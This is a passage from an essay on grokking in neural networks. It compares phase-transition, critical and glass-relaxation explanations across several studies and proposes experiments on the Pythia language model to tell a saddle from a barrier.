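In the third diagnostic, Bi and colleagues measured how much m varied between seeds, which peaks near the threshold. The peak should keep growing with size as a power law if the change is a phase transition, and level off if it is a smooth crossover. They compared the two curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rates how well a formula fits and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the main experiment and 16.8 in the follow-up.

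On the usual interpretation, these differences make the levelling-off curve about 300 and 4,400 times less plausible than the power law. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest. Both formulas have two adjustable numbers, so the scores differ only because of fit. Assuming each prime supplies one peak, the levelling-off curve's average squared error was 2.4 times the power law's across 13 primes and 16 times across six. Bi and colleagues tested only one simple levelling-off curve, on primes spanning less than a tenfold range, so a curve that levels off at much larger primes might fit just as well.

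Finally, they asked what type of transition it was. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the system jumps between two states that can coexist at the threshold. In a continuous or critical transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated, the state changes without a jump, but its fluctuations become very large.

A deeply negative minimum of U suggests a first-order transition rather than a continuous one. Extrapolated to infinitely large primes, the minimum was about 0.00 ± 0.16 in the main experiment, which leans towards a continuous transition, and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the follow-up, which points towards a first-order one. But near a first-order threshold the seeds should split into two groups. Bi and colleagues found only one group, and they leave the type of transition unresolved.

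### A threshold in data, not in time

Bi and colleagues varied the share of training data, so their result shows where networks end up, not how quickly they get there. Each point on their graphs summarises the end of 50 separate runs. The graph would look the same whether a network trained on 46% of the pairs reached its organised state in a sudden jump or by slow, steady progress.

The limit of 40,000 steps per run may still affect the result, because grokking takes much longer with less data. If each percentage point of data removed increased the number of steps needed by 40% to 50%, as in Power and colleagues' experiments on a related task, cutting the share from 46% to 36% would multiply that number by about 29 to 58. A network that generalised after 2,000 steps at 46% would then need at least about 58,000 steps at 36%, which is over the limit.

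The threshold might therefore partly separate networks that had already generalised from those that would have generalised later. Repeating the follow-up with runs ten times as long would show whether the crossing moves to a lower share. If it stayed near 0.418, that would be much stronger evidence of a real boundary between final states.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to a test over time. It also uses p as the size, but measures when each run first reaches 50% accuracy on unseen pairs. It defines the width of the transition as the relative spread of these times between runs, and fits that width over seven values of p. Direct estimates of five constants, including ν, differed from the theory's values by 1.2% to 9.7%.

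This agreement is impressive, but the five comparisons are not independent, because the theoretical values are constructed to satisfy the standard equations linking such constants. The spread between runs also doesn't measure how sharply a single run improves. If every network improved at the same slow rate from 0% to 100% over exactly 10,000 steps, they would all pass 50% at the same step, and the measured width would be zero even though no network had jumped.

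### Boiling water, magnets and glass

Physicists have proposed three main pictures of grokking: a first-order transition, a critical transition and the slow settling of a glass.

Rubin and colleagues argue for a first-order transition in two-layer networks. Their order parameter is how closely each neuron's weights match a feature of the target. Below a threshold, none of the neurons match the feature. Above it, some match it closely while the others still don't, much as droplets of water form in steam. Each neuron is in one state or the other, but the proportion of matching neurons can grow gradually, so even a first-order transition need not make the whole network improve suddenly.

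Their theory describes networks that have trained with noise until they settle into equilibrium. Like Bi and colleagues, they vary the amount of data rather than training time, and they also vary the noise and the network's width. To make the equations solvable, they use an approximation that removes the gap between performance on seen and unseen examples, which is the gap that defines grokking. The theory is better at explaining how features form than why generalisation comes late.

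*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* and Wang's (2026) *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* both support the critical picture. Wang fed the slopes from training into a rule adapted from an earthquake model, in which a large slope at one weight spills over to others and can set off a cascade. The largest cascade grew as N^D, where N is the number of weights. D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned their task to 1.20 afterwards, so with ten times as many weights, the largest cascade was about 8 times as big before learning and 16 times as big after it.

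Random slopes gave a D of 0.99, which suggests that the change reflects something real about training. But Wang's main task had only four examples, used for both training and testing, so there was no delayed generalisation to explain. D also rose continuously during training, which shows a change in how the slopes relate to one another but does not by itself show a singularity.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that grokking is slow because the network gets stuck in a poor arrangement, not because it has to cross a threshold. The paper compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and becomes a glass because its molecules lose the freedom to move before they can form a crystal. On this account, when training loss falls quickly, the gradients become tiny and the weights almost stop moving before the network has found a general solution.

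Zhang, Shang and colleagues tested for a first-order transition by estimating how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. On the two tasks that a one-layer transformer could learn, weights that generalised filled a much larger volume than weights that only memorised, and the volume did not shrink anywhere between the two. They reject a first-order transition because it would normally produce a bottleneck there. They also built an optimiser that explores more widely, and it nearly eliminated the delay between memorising and generalising even though the weights kept growing.

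However, their map's only coordinates are loss and accuracy, so two networks that match on both occupy the same place even if a barrier separates their weights. Their experiments also used half of all the pairs for training, above the threshold of about 40% that Bi and colleagues found for addition. We would expect general solutions to dominate at that share whether or not a transition occurs at a smaller share.

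Chan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, looked for glass-like behaviour during training itself. The distance the weights moved in 20 steps fell from about 1 to 0.01 in the first 100 steps, and to about 0.0001 by step 10,000. When the researchers copied a network at the start of training and disturbed each copy slightly differently, the copies drifted apart. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 steps stayed almost identical for a long time. Glass also responds less to disturbances as it ages. After memorising, the networks' weights moved in nearly straight lines.

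These measurements fit a glass, but they don't distinguish it from slow descent near a saddle. A network moving down a long, gentle slope would also move slowly and in a straight line, and might stay close to its copies. The effect of swapping weights is more distinctive, because it suggests that the network benefits from leaving its present path.

The glass picture and a phase transition could both be right. The share of data might determine whether a general solution is the preferred final state, while glass-like slowness determines how long the network takes to reach it. The first-order and critical pictures conflict more directly, and experiments with larger primes and more seeds would help decide between them. Researchers could also test for hysteresis, in which the threshold depends on the direction of change. They could train networks on 46% of the pairs, gradually reduce the share,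 and see whether the networks keep the general solution below the point where new networks can find it. If the networks did keep it, that would favour a first-order transition.

### An experiment on a language model

One experiment could distinguish a saddle from a barrier in a language model. The 160-million-weight Pythia model is a good candidate because all ten seeds learned to complete a repeated string, each between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Researchers could restart a run from the earlier checkpoint, feed it the same data in the same order and save the weights at every update. A thousand copies would take up only about 640 gigabytes.

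Researchers would then measure the loss on several thousand repeated strings at every update. If it had been falling at the same rate since long before the apparent jump, the jump would be an artefact of the score or the spacing of the checkpoints. If the loss did start falling faster, they would start new training branches from each of several points on the plateau, including some well before the improvement began.

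In the most important branch, the model would train by plain gradient descent on one large, fixed sample of text. Each step would use the exact gradient of the loss on that sample, including any penalty on the weights, and the learning rate would be small enough to guarantee that the loss falls throughout the step. Training this way cannot cross a barrier, so if the model still learned to complete the strings, a downhill route must have led from the plateau, at least for that sample.

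If the branch failed to learn, the result would be harder to interpret, since plain gradient descent might just need far more steps than Adam. Other branches would then vary the batch size while keeping the learning rate fixed. If a barrier were causing the delay, smaller batches should make it much shorter, and branches with the same settings should escape at very different times. A saddle would be more likely if the exact branch kept moving slowly along a direction in which the loss curved downward.

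Copying attention patterns from the finished model into each copy saved during training would show at which update the rest of the network first became able to use those patterns. The Pythia experiments don't show this. If it happened long before the jump, most of the solution was already in place, but the attention patterns had not yet formed.

Testing for a phase transition would require a series of tasks of increasing size. Researchers could train the same model on artificial languages with larger and larger vocabularies, using many seeds for each. They would measure how long the ability takes to rise from 10% to 90%, as a fraction of the training time before the rise. In a phase transition over training time, that fraction should keep shrinking towards zero as the vocabulary grows. If it levelled off at, say, a tenth, the change would be fast but still gradual, even if it looked sudden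 on a graph of the whole run.
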